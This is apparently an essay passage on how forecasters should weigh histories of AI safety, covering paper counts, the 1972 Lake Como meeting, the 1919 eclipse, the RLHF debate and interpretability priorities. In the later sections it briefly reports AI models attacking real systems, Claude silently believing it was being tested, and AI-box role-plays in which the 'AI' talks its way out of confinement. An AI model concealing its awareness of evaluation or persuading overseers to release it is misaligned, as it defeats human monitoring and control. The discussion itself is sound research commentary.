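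Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps and ask readers to interpret the results with caution. Their review is good evidence that a large body of peer-reviewed research addresses the safety of present systems, and that equating AI safety with existential risk leaves this research out. But we can't infer from it what most AI safety researchers work on.

Silva and Serena Oduro's study of conference papers uses a much narrower definition. A paper counts as AI safety if it is about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. General work on reliability goes into a separate class, so most of the largest group in the previous review would not count. Silva and Oduro call definitions "a design choice" and publish their rules for borderline cases. They used language models to apply these rules to the titles and abstracts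 of every main-track paper from ten conferences.

| Year | AI safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The growth is too large for any single rule about borderline papers to explain, but the estimate of the field's share in a given year is less certain. For example, Silva and Oduro count research on the inner workings of AI models as safety if it gives general insight into how they represent things or reason. These papers, together with a few on monitoring, made up 56% of safety papers in 2020 and about a third in 2025. Without them, the field's share would have risen from about 0.2% to 4.3%. That growth would be even faster, but the 2025 share, which the forecaster has to double, would be a third smaller, and the target in her template would fall from about 13% to about 9%.

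Comparing this count with Roytburg and Miller's shows how much a definition can matter. Roytburg and Miller compiled 114 safety keywords by hand from surveys of the field, and their definition of safety includes robustness and all work on explaining AI decisions. Safety-only papers make up similar shares of the two collections, 2.8% of Roytburg and Miller's and 3.1% of Silva and Oduro's, but the studies often disagree about which papers count as safety. Among papers that appear in both collections, only 27% of those that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety passed Silva and Oduro's first screen as safety. Silva and Oduro put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. The two studies agreed much better on ethics, at 81%.

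Who applies a definition seems to matter less. Silva and Oduro gave the same instructions to a second language model, and the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as either safety or ethics. Agreement was easier because most papers are obviously irrelevant, but it stayed high after a correction for chance. The models agreed only 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper for it to count.

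The study, which is mainly about racism, contains a safeguard worth copying. Silva and Oduro drew on the theorist Sylvia Wynter's criticism of Western ideas of the human to predict that researchers would describe racial harm as a matter of bias rather than safety. The prediction would fail if papers on racial harm used the language of safety. Their classification rules put most work on social bias in the ethics class, so counting the papers in each class would have confirmed the prediction almost automatically. They therefore also recorded the words each abstract used for the harm, whichever class the paper was in. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race used safety terms. The forecaster can likewise check growth in papers against something her definition doesn't determine, such as the number of people safety organisations employ.

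Silva and Oduro also found that 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about keeping control of AI systems, deceptive AI, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. This seems to support Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's finding that existential risk takes up little of the literature. But Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops, journals and company reports. The two findings may agree because both studies missed the same sources, where these topics could be more common.

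### Where the story starts

Histories of AI safety that start with Turing and Good begin with the fear of losing control of machines. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts with safety science and puts that fear near the end. Safety science is the discipline that works out how to keep machinery, aircraft and other systems from causing unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment.

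Fearnley and Habli borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated and deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. It now also covers adults at work, online messages and behaviour that isn't meant to hurt anyone. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has widened in the same way as AI has developed, though they don't say whether this is progress. The term now also covers new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing.

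Fearnley and Habli's history and the one by Burden et al. can both be accurate, because the first traces the use of a word and the second traces a concern. But the idea of creep suggests that one community gradually broadened its own concept. Fearnley and Habli note that they are also comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular, so part of the change may be a difference between two communities. Good was already writing about how to keep an "ultraintelligent" machine under control in 1965, and he didn't arrive at that concern by broadening an engineering standard.

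In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, David Krueger, a founding research director at the UK government's AI safety institute, recalls that people worried about existential risk adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015. He believes they did so to make their concern respectable, by including problems such as how to stop self-driving cars from crashing. Publications alone would not reveal this explanation. Some of them later promoted the phrase "AI existential safety" because the broader name had diluted the original meaning. Krueger also mentions a colleague who recently said that he did alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

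If he is right, the breadth that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found results partly from a choice about labels. Any count based on keywords can also mislead the forecaster. A researcher who spent ten years on the same problem could seem to enter the field, leave it and come back, just because the fashionable word had changed. The forecaster can reduce this error by defining the field by the problem studied, as Silva and Oduro did, and applying that definition to every year.

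*An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens a collection of articles by historians, starts earlier still. It treats the usual beginnings of AI, Turing's 1950 paper and a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth, as origin myths, and places AI within a history of management and control that goes back to the 1500s. This starting point brings in military funders, colonial administration and poorly paid data workers, which a history of ideas can easily miss. It is of little use for measuring growth, because it doesn't identify a first decade that can be compared with those of other fields.

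### A conference on Lake Como

In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the dangers of what they called machine intelligence. Donald Michie of Edinburgh University organised the meeting, and the Rockefeller Foundation hosted and funded it. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from the foundation's records and Michie's papers.

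Their list of risks sounds familiar today. They feared that people would lose control of complex systems because they couldn't understand them, and that machines would take over decisions from humans. They also worried about "political megalomaniacs" with computers and cut-throat international competition. On the first and last days, Michie used the same questionnaire to ask everyone how soon machines would match adult human intelligence, with answers from five to fifty years, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual takeover. He later published answers from 67 British and American computer scientists.

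Little came of the conference. The participants signed a cautious statement saying that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Michie then asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, tried to arrange another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and proposed an undergraduate course, but he failed to keep his colleagues interested.

Histories of AI safety tend to omit all this. The *Timeline of AI safety* has three entries for the 1970s: a 1974 article, a novel and some remarks by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin in a book. But it lists three role-playing exercises from 2002 and 2005. In each, Yudkowsky played an AI and persuaded one other person to let it out of confinement. Burden et al. mention the same article and then move on to Vinge's 1993 essay.

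Powell argues that two habits among historians of AI gave them no reason to look for pioneers who worried about their own research. Insiders such as Pamela McCorduck wrote the first histories and celebrated the field's pioneers. Later historians became interested in its critics, above all Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT who condemned his colleagues in a 1976 book. Powell found only one earlier mention of the conference by a historian, Margaret Boden, who wrote that the AI pioneer John McCarthy had refused to attend. The foundation's records show that he attended as a speaker.

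The conference had no successors, so a historian explaining how the present field arose could reasonably leave it out. A forecaster has to count failed attempts to get an unbiased success rate. Starting in 2000 gives one attempt to organise work on AI risk, which grew, while starting in 1972 gives at least two, the first of which stalled despite the involvement of a major foundation and some of the best-known researchers in AI. The conference was a single five-day meeting, not a funded field, so it reveals little about the effect of funding. It is better evidence that there may be other attempts recorded in archives that nobody has examined.

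Powell's account also has a plot. Powell calls the participants' claim that it was too early to speculate "disingenuous" and attributes it to their politics and to fears about funding. The claim is hard to take at face value, since they spent several days speculating. The evidence about funding is less direct. Michie's first plans mentioned only threats, but by the time of the meeting the agenda also included benefits. In between, he had learned that a government review by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to move money away from his kind of research. The timing fits, but Powell writes only that the review might have influenced Michie, and asks for more research on individual participants.

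The archive is incomplete. Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a genuine member of the conference. But the villa's director grouped her with the other wives, and the written outline of the proceedings omits her, so nobody can now tell what she contributed.

### Yudkowsky's failed predictions

A list of someone's past predictions is also a history, and it has the same selection problems. In June 2022 Yudkowsky was telling readers that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should not give this estimate more weight than one from any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He supported this with examples of what he considered Yudkowsky's overconfidence.

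Two of Yudkowsky's predictions had clearly failed. In 1999 he expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably in 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel considered his other examples more debatable. One came from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with modest computers making a breakthrough that would suddenly transform the world. In 2022 Garfinkel thought this would very likely prove wrong, but the prediction was unresolved, and judgments of unresolved predictions depend on when they are made.

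The list also changes the story of the field's first institute. As Garfinkel understands it, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute. Its staff wanted to build a superintelligence quickly because they thought nothing else could control the danger. Burden et al. instead attribute the founding to the enormous good that a safe AI could do, so in their account the institute starts with hope and discovers risk later.

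Garfinkel was unusually frank about how he chose his examples. He headed the list "some cherry-picked examples" and wrote that a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He defended choosing bad examples by saying that many readers already respected Yudkowsky greatly and that Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. After the post attracted criticism, Garfinkel explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists some years before and come away with a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record. When writing the post, he used the examples that came to mind first. He had meant to present them as the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but dropped that claim when he realised that they were very plausibly a biased sample. He regretted not explaining this in the post.

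Replying to Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made bold claims, so judging people by their failures rewards those who said little. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but after correcting for that he would still give Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight, because few people have produced so many important ideas. Garfinkel answered that someone can be unusually original without giving unusually reliable probabilities.

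Another researcher, Rohin Shah, explained why the probabilities matter, using the example of a funder deciding whether to spend money on preventing pandemics that could end humanity. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, the value of that work falls by a factor of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, the value falls by less than half. Ngo thought that few real decisions are so simple, and that funders do better to divide their resources among several worldviews than to settle on one number.

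Much of this disagreement is about how the record should be used. Someone looking for ideas to investigate can follow Ngo and ignore many failures, but a forecaster deciding how far to trust a probability has to count them. Two examples show that Yudkowsky has made confident predictions that failed, but not how often he does so, because almost anyone who publishes forecasts for twenty years will have made several bad ones. Garfinkel considered this objection and replied that few people in their early twenties conclude that a technology will kill everyone within a decade and help found an organisation to deal with it. That makes the nanotechnology example more informative than an ordinary youthful mistake, though it is still a single example.

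For a fair comparison, she would have to choose a body of writing in advance, extract every prediction with a date, and do the same for other forecasters of the time, including Hanson. Garfinkel notes that in the same debate Hanson praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

### What participants know

Most of these histories come from people who work in or near the field. There is a good case for relying on them, because participants know about unpublished projects and can explain why they chose one problem over another. A database search would not have produced Krueger's account of the name "AI safety", for example.

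Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Studying People to Study AI* that literature reviews cover published research, whereas researchers can also describe what deters them from doing other kinds. They surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Silva and Oduro had found that only about 1% of safety papers include a study of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. Bo and colleagues found broad agreement that such studies are valuable, although technical researchers rated them lower than others did. The biggest obstacles were a lack of time, money and access to participants. The paper counts alone might have suggested that safety researchers see no value in these studies, and would not have revealed the obstacles, which a funder could help reduce.

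Surveys of insiders have gaps as well. Bo and colleagues surveyed people who had worked in the field for 4.4 years on average, so most could say little about how it developed before 2020. They recruited mainly from attendees of a 2026 conference, which excluded most of those who had given up and left. A forecaster who wants to know why people leave AI safety would have to find people who have left and ask them.

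Participants may also misremember or flatter themselves. Krueger describes other people's motives about a decade later, and presents the account as his own view. Emails or meeting notes from 2015 would be a good test of it, as the Rockefeller files corrected the story about McCarthy.

The forecaster can combine these histories if she uses each one only for claims that its sources can support.

| History | Frame | What it leaves out | Claims it can support |
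|---|---|---|---|
| *Timeline of AI safety* | Organisations, one funder's grants, and earlier work partly taken from MIRI's list | Most work without a grant, an organisation or a well-known author | When organisations started and when certain grants arrived |
| Burden et al. | Existential risk, from Turing onwards, with two authors for the 2000s | Other groups in the 2000s, and attempts that led nowhere | What the leading thinkers argued and in what order |
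| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Mostly peer-reviewed papers with words such as "safe" or "robust" | Forums and most preprints | Much published research addresses the safety of present systems |
| Silva and Oduro | Papers from ten conferences, 2020–2025, under a narrow definition | Preprints, workshops, journals and company reports | The field's share of these conferences rose steeply |
| Roytburg and Miller | Papers from twelve conferences, chosen with a broad list of keywords | Preprints, and safety work that uses other words | How many conference papers fall under a broad definition |
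| Fearnley and Habli | The word "safety", starting from engineering | Early worries about AI that didn't use the word | People now apply the word to more kinds of harm |
| Powell | Archives of one conference in 1972 and its aftermath | Undocumented contributions, and other forgotten attempts | Leading researchers discussed AI risk in the 1970s, and the effort stalled |
| Garfinkel | Predictions by one person, chosen because they looked bad | Successful predictions, and other people's records | Yudkowsky has made confident predictions that failed |
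| Krueger | One participant's memory of how the field's names changed | The views of others who chose the names | A possible motive, to check against documents from the time |
| Bo and colleagues | A survey and interviews of current researchers | Most people who left, and most of the period before 2020 | What current researchers say prevents them from studying people |

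## Deciding what caused the outcome

A forecaster who has checked the dates and sources of an account still has to decide what caused the outcome, and interpretation bias can affect that decision. Suppose historians agree that a foundation paid for a field's first workshops in 1990 and that the field had tripled in size by 2000. Readers can still disagree about whether the money caused the growth if they already held different beliefs about how money affects research.

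### The 1919 eclipse

The solar eclipse of 29 May 1919 shows how differently people can interpret the same measurements. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). A calculation that Eddington called Newtonian, which assumed that light has weight but space is not curved, predicted half as much, 0.87 arcseconds. During an eclipse, astronomers could photograph the stars around the Sun and compare their positions with those in photographs taken at night. In the textbook account, British astronomers did this, got Einstein's figure, and so gave scientists good reason to abandon Newton's theory of gravity.

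They used three instruments. Eddington took one to Príncipe, an island off West Africa, where cloud spoiled all but two of his photographic plates. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson of the Royal Greenwich Observatory took the other two to Sobral in Brazil, where the sky was mostly clear. *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) restates the results with modern error estimates. *Not Only Because of Theory* (Kennefick, 2007) adds the results of a re-measurement that the observatory's staff published in 1979. All deflections in the table are in arcseconds. An "astrographic" lens has a wide field of view for photographing stars.

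| Instrument | Usable eclipse plates | Result in 1919 | Result in 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-inch lens, Sobral | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Astrographic lens, Príncipe | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | None, as the plates are lost |
| Astrographic lens, Sobral | 16 | 0.93, with no stated error | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The expeditions' report described the third result but gave it no weight. In 1980, Earman and Glymour argued that there was no decisive reason to reject the plates behind that result while keeping Eddington's two cloudy ones. They blamed Eddington's bias, which later writers traced to his pacifism.

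Kennefick's archival research indicates that Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, rejected the astrographic plates from Sobral, so Eddington's politics can hardly explain the decision. Dyson directed the measurement of the Sobral plates at Greenwich in September 1919, while Eddington worked on his own plates in Cambridge. The note rejecting the astrographic result appears to be in Dyson's handwriting, and Eddington seems to have learned of the 4-inch result by letter. Dyson had also doubted Einstein's theory, and in 1920 he wrote to a colleague that the result was contrary to his expectations.

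Dyson also had reason to distrust the plates before he knew the result. The observers in Brazil noticed that the astrographic telescope had lost focus during the eclipse, probably because the Sun had heated its mirror. Dyson reported this to the Royal Astronomical Society in June, and the first measurements date from September. A change of focus can alter a photograph's scale, which shifts the stars much as gravity does. Astronomers can separate the two effects because gravity shifts the stars nearest the Sun most, while a change of scale shifts the farthest ones most. But the images were so poor that the Greenwich team measured them in only one direction and lost much of the information about scale. The team got a deflection of 0.93 when they estimated the scale from these plates, and 1.52 when they assumed that the change of focus had not altered it. The second figure is close to what the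 later team found by measuring in both directions.

Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found a statistical mistake in Earman and Glymour's 1980 argument. Earman and Glymour gave the rejected Sobral result an uncertainty of 0.48, about the same as the 0.45 for Príncipe, and concluded that the two deserved similar weight. But the 0.48 only measures how much the Sobral plates differed from one another. It doesn't include errors that affect every plate, like the error of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high. Eddington's 0.45 for Príncipe allowed for such errors. If only the differences between his plates are counted, the uncertainty is 0.22.

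Even with the weight that Earman and Glymour proposed, the rejected plates would not have changed the conclusion. The usual method weights each result by 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty, which gives weights of about 30.9, 4.9 and 4.3. The weighted average is (30.9 × 1.98 + 4.9 × 1.61 + 4.3 × 0.93) ÷ 40.1, or 1.82, with an uncertainty of 0.16. This average is well within one standard deviation of Einstein's prediction and about six standard deviations from the Newtonian one.

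Dyson's first draft averaged the two Sobral results, and he noted that the answer, 1.83, was very close to Einstein's value. Eddington objected because he thought it arbitrary to improve the agreement by including a result that disagreed. Someone determined to prove Einstein right would probably have let the average stand.

The defence has limits. Kennefick accepts that Eddington's hopes may have made him anxious to extract a result from plates that another astronomer would have thrown away. The philosopher Samuel Schindler, whom Bolinska and Martin discuss, thinks that the astronomers lacked good experimental grounds for their choice of data but could reasonably use theory to guide it. If he is right, they behaved rationally, but the eclipse is weaker evidence that scientists can use data to decide between theories, because the astronomers relied partly on a theory to choose the data.

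The charge of fraud grew as people repeated it. Kennefick traces it from Earman and Glymour's careful article, through two popular books, to online reviewers who wrote that Eddington had faked his results. Stephen Hawking wrote in 1988 that a later examination of the photographs had found errors as large as the effect, although the re-measurement had supported the original conclusion. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, who defend Eddington, mistakenly list Bolinska and Martin among those who endorse the charge. Bolinska and Martin provisionally accept Kennefick's defence. A forecaster who finds a striking claim about an episode should follow the citations back to whoever examined the records.

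### A three-part test

Bolinska and Martin use the eclipse to explain how a scholar can show that a case is canonical, meaning that its outcome depended on the factors the question is about. The scholar has to defend three claims about such a factor:

- **Cause:** the factor contributed to the outcome.
- **Alternative:** the factor might plausibly have been different.
- **Sensitivity:** if it had been different, the outcome would have been different too.

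They illustrate the test with their trip to work. They rode bicycles, which sometimes break. But if they live within walking distance, they would have arrived anyway, so their arrival did not depend on the bicycles working.

Eddington's politics could easily have been different, but the explanation fails on the other two claims. Dyson, not Eddington, rejected the plates, and keeping them would have left the average close to Einstein's prediction. The measurements are a better explanation, because they led Dyson to a conclusion he had not expected and they could have come out differently. Kennefick suggests that the 4-inch lens may have gone to Brazil as a backup. Without it, the astronomers would have had one result of 0.93 from a faulty telescope and one of 1.61 with a large error, which would have settled little.

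A standard case for one question can be useless for another. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals. Clarifying Confusions*, asks whether anyone would have made the 1919 eclipse observation if Eddington had not been a Quaker. His first impression is that nobody would have, because Eddington's religion gave him an unusual reason to promote a German physicist's theory. The letters that Kennefick found make this less likely. Dyson had pointed out in 1917 how well the eclipse suited the test, and Eddington later credited the expeditions to Dyson's enthusiasm. But even if the expeditions did happen because of Eddington's faith, that would bear on how scientists choose projects, not on how they weigh evidence.

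Bolinska and Martin add a rule about the burden of proof, which is to assume that scientists broadly followed the accepted methods of their time unless someone shows otherwise. This is a sensible guard against cynicism, but it could also introduce interpretation bias, because a scholar who starts by assuming good reasoning will tend to find it. The conclusion about the eclipse does not depend on the rule, since letters and worksheets survive, but the conclusion about an episode with few records might.

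### Why sensitivity needs other cases

In *Thinking through Historical Cases*, Virmajoki objects that the test usually requires comparison with similar cases. This objection applies to the sensitivity claim, because a scholar has to know how such outcomes usually respond to such changes before saying that this one would have been different.

Bolinska and Martin's second example supports him, because they look outside the case to judge what caused the outcome. James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA in 1953 by building models from its chemical parts, while Rosalind Franklin worked from X-ray photographs. Watson and Crick may have got there first because model-building was the better strategy, or because Franklin's male colleagues held her back. To judge the first explanation, Bolinska and Martin turn to an earlier race to find the structure of protein, in which Linus Pauling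 built models and beat three British scientists who worked from X-ray photographs. To judge the second, they would ask how Franklin's colleague Maurice Wilkins worked with other women and whether her college was generally a good place for female scientists.

In a later article, *Frameworks in Historiography*, Virmajoki argues that historians need a set of assumptions, which he calls a framework, to identify which events mattered. For example, a historian who says that Eddington would have gone to Príncipe even without his faith is assuming that only scientific considerations motivate scientists. Two people with different frameworks can therefore agree on everything that happened but disagree about what would have happened in other circumstances. Virmajoki recommends spelling out what would have happened, step by step, because this forces people to state generalisations they would otherwise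 leave out.

Virmajoki also rejects the part of the test, accepted by many writers, that limits historians to changes that could really have occurred. He thinks it confuses whether a change was likely with what would have followed from it. He would suppose that one factor was different and that nothing else affecting the outcome changed independently. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), for example, Robert Fogel modelled the American economy without railways and concluded that it would have been little different. We can learn from this how much railways contributed without explaining how the country could have failed to build them.

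The forecaster can use both ideas. To find out what a foundation's money did for a field, she can imagine the field without that money, even if that was unlikely. To advise a funder, she also needs to consider whether someone else would have paid, because if so, the funder's refusal would have changed little.

Virmajoki says that judging sensitivity is difficult but possible, and the difficulty varies with the subject. The eclipse case also needed comparisons, but they were with heated mirrors and averages of measurements, which scientists understand well. Nobody has equally reliable knowledge of what happens to a young field when its funding disappears. A researcher using a case to learn whether money matters would already need to know the answer to interpret the case. Fields that lost a funder, or nearly got one, would help her more than more detail about the field that succeeded.

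### Training on human feedback

The same difficulty arises in a dispute about the recent history of AI safety, over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge samples of output from a language model that has already learned to predict text. A second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, released in November 2022. People who worry about AI still disagree about whether the method was a success for safety, spurred the development of more powerful AI, or would have arrived anyway.

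Paul Christiano, who had led some of the work at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), two months after the release. He writes that he first proposed the approach in 2015, when most researchers he talked to considered it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could work so that researchers could move on to its deeper problems, such as what to do when people can't tell whether an output is good. The first project succeeded in 2017. He hoped to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but the team didn't finish one until 2019. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

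He argues that the work helped safety because researchers learn more from building a basic solution and studying its failures than from speculating about them. Several more ambitious proposals use the same parts, including debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. He thinks the work had little effect on the power and profitability of AI, because developers could have got similar results by training models to imitate good examples, and others would have adopted human feedback once it mattered commercially.

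Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano posted the essay, disagreed. He thought this training was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for the development of powerful AI as about $10 billion of extra investment, and credited most of that to human feedback. Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He said people would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

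Some of the disagreement between Habryka and Christiano disappeared once they defined their terms. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was only 2–5%. Christiano accepted that. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later, while Habryka guessed 8–16 weeks. These estimates are for the whole product. In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that his own work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

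Christiano objected that if ChatGPT alone accounted for $10 billion, all the other influences on investment would add up to far more than investment actually varies. He later withdrew part of this objection. If 100 independent influences each move investment up or down by $10 billion, their combined standard deviation is √(100 × 10²), or $100 billion, rather than $1,000 billion. Another commenter pointed out that if a company needed both of its founders, each founder can truthfully say that the company would not exist without them. A forecaster should therefore not expect the effects of separate causes to add up to 100%.

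The rest of the disagreement came from their general views of history. Christiano wrote that he tends to think fundamentals matter more, whereas Habryka tends to see events as contingent and random, and that they differed in this way about other technologies too. These views strongly influenced what each man took the release of ChatGPT to show, so interpretation bias is a danger for both, though either view could be right.

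The available comparisons don't settle the matter. Christiano cited two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and said reinforcement learning had made the second only modestly better. But commenters explained that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. Both models therefore learned from human feedback, so the comparison tests only one way of using it. OpenAI may also have trained them on different data.

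In February 2023 Habryka offered a new comparison, Microsoft's Bing chatbot Sydney. It had behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable, and he relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without reinforcement learning did not. Habryka then offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney without reinforcement learning, the chatbot would keep failing much worse than ChatGPT. His offer was the best part of the exchange because it committed him to a prediction that could turn out wrong.

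He had less justification for raising his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after analysts reported that it had reached 100 million monthly users. The number is evidence that ChatGPT mattered, but it doesn't show how much of its popularity came from human feedback.

The three readings are compatible. The method could have helped safety researchers and sped up commercial AI, and someone else could have introduced it a year or two later. One critic argued that the work made no difference if others would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that most contributions in science and engineering matter by making things happen sooner. So the forecaster should ask how much later the outcome would have come without the work, and look for documents to help estimate the delay.

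| Reading | What the outcome must have depended on | Documents from the time that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A success for safety | Later safety research needed the method and would have started later without it | Research plans from 2017 to 2020, and the methods that later safety projects reused |
| A spur to more powerful AI | A chatbot without the method would have attracted far fewer users and less money | OpenAI's tests, before the launch, of chatbots trained with and without it |
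| It would have arrived anyway | Other laboratories were already close to using it for their own reasons | Plans and experiments from 2019 to 2022 by teams with no link to Christiano's |

Habryka asked for evidence that an unconnected laboratory would also have trained a chatbot on human feedback. DeepMind described such a chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. But Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Sparrow paper, had worked on the method at OpenAI before Christiano took over the team, so Sparrow is weak evidence of what an unconnected laboratory would have done.

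Records of what people expected before ChatGPT's launch would also help. Habryka recalled that Christiano used to think a large commercial effect unlikely, but said he might be misremembering and suggested going back through their old comments. Filan (2021) interviewed Christiano about the dangers of AI and techniques for reducing them a year before the launch. The forecaster can trust an interview like this more than Habryka's or Christiano's memory in 2023, because neither the interviewer nor Christiano knew then what would happen.

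### A case still in progress

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, announced new priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into meaningful parts. Over the past year it has turned towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Historians have not yet agreed on why the team changed, so the forecaster can compare the explanations before their predictions have been tested.

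She should begin with what people expected. In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that researchers might be about to make a great advance. He set the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027, and said he would bet strongly on something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

Lindsey now gives several reasons for the change. AI models have misbehaved in ways that need investigation, including attacks on real computer systems. Newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while methods that translate internal activity into ordinary language have made progress. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these methods, though the team does not consider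 them reliable enough to be the main defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. One model puts a piece of a language model's internal activity into words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the words alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

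The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a bleaker account of the field. In 2023, researchers found a way to break a network's activity into features that seemed to represent single concepts, and they were optimistic. By 2024–2025, different teams were getting different features from the same model, and a feature that supposedly represented "God" could respond to unrelated text. The features generally did no better than simpler methods in practical uses such as lie detection, and researchers gave up hope of finding a single technique that would explain everything.

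These accounts share many facts but differ over the cause. Lindsey puts the growing need for practical work first, while the blog post puts the failure of the old methods first. Comparing the dates, as with the perceptron, helps a little. Lindsey mentions that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic released that model in November 2026, so this finding can't have started a change already under way for a year, though it may be a reason to continue it.

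In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a similar turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. This was before the models and incidents of 2026. An earlier post in the same series reported negative results for a method of breaking activity into features, which supports the view that disappointing results played a part, at least at DeepMind. But the practical work was attractive too. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited the influence of an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model knew it was being tested. The two teams also read each other's work, so they are not independent cases.

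The forecaster could next look at university groups, which have no commercial models to monitor. If they also give up on complete explanations, the failure of the methods is the more likely cause. If they keep pursuing them, the companies' needs probably mattered more. The comparison would be imperfect because universities may copy the companies or lack access to the largest models. Anthropic's planning documents from late 2025 would be better evidence, if they become public.

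She should also be careful about calling Amodei's forecast a failure. His 2027 goal was to detect problems, which does not require fully explaining how a model works, and the new priorities may help achieve that goal. Someone who already knows that the team changed direction could easily misread his essay as a promise of full understanding and find it naive.

### Hindsight and the opposite outcome

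Psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of the past. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%. Others learned that the British had won, and when they judged how likely each outcome had been on the evidence in the account, they gave a British victory 57%. Fischhoff falsely told another group that the Gurkhas had won. They gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among people who did not know the result.

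The facts that participants considered relevant also depended on the outcome they had heard, so hindsight bias can contribute to interpretation bias. If a field had both a generous foundation and hostile critics from the start, readers will notice the foundation if they know the field flourished and the critics if they know it stalled. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and their estimates were still too high. So the forecaster can't correct the bias just by deciding to ignore what she knows.

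Later experiments have confirmed the effect, though it is often smaller. In a 2004 review of 95 studies, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found an average shift of 0.39 standard deviations, which is moderate by psychology's usual standards.

Expertise does not remove the problem. In two studies reported in 1998, Philip Tetlock asked professional observers of world politics about close calls, small changes that might have sent history in another direction. Experts tended to reject a close call if it threatened their theory of why events had turned out as they did. When their own forecasts had failed, they became more willing to accept close calls, which let them say they had almost been right. Someone who had predicted that hardliners would regain control of the Soviet Union, for instance, could point out that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Both tendencies were stronger among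 experts who preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions.
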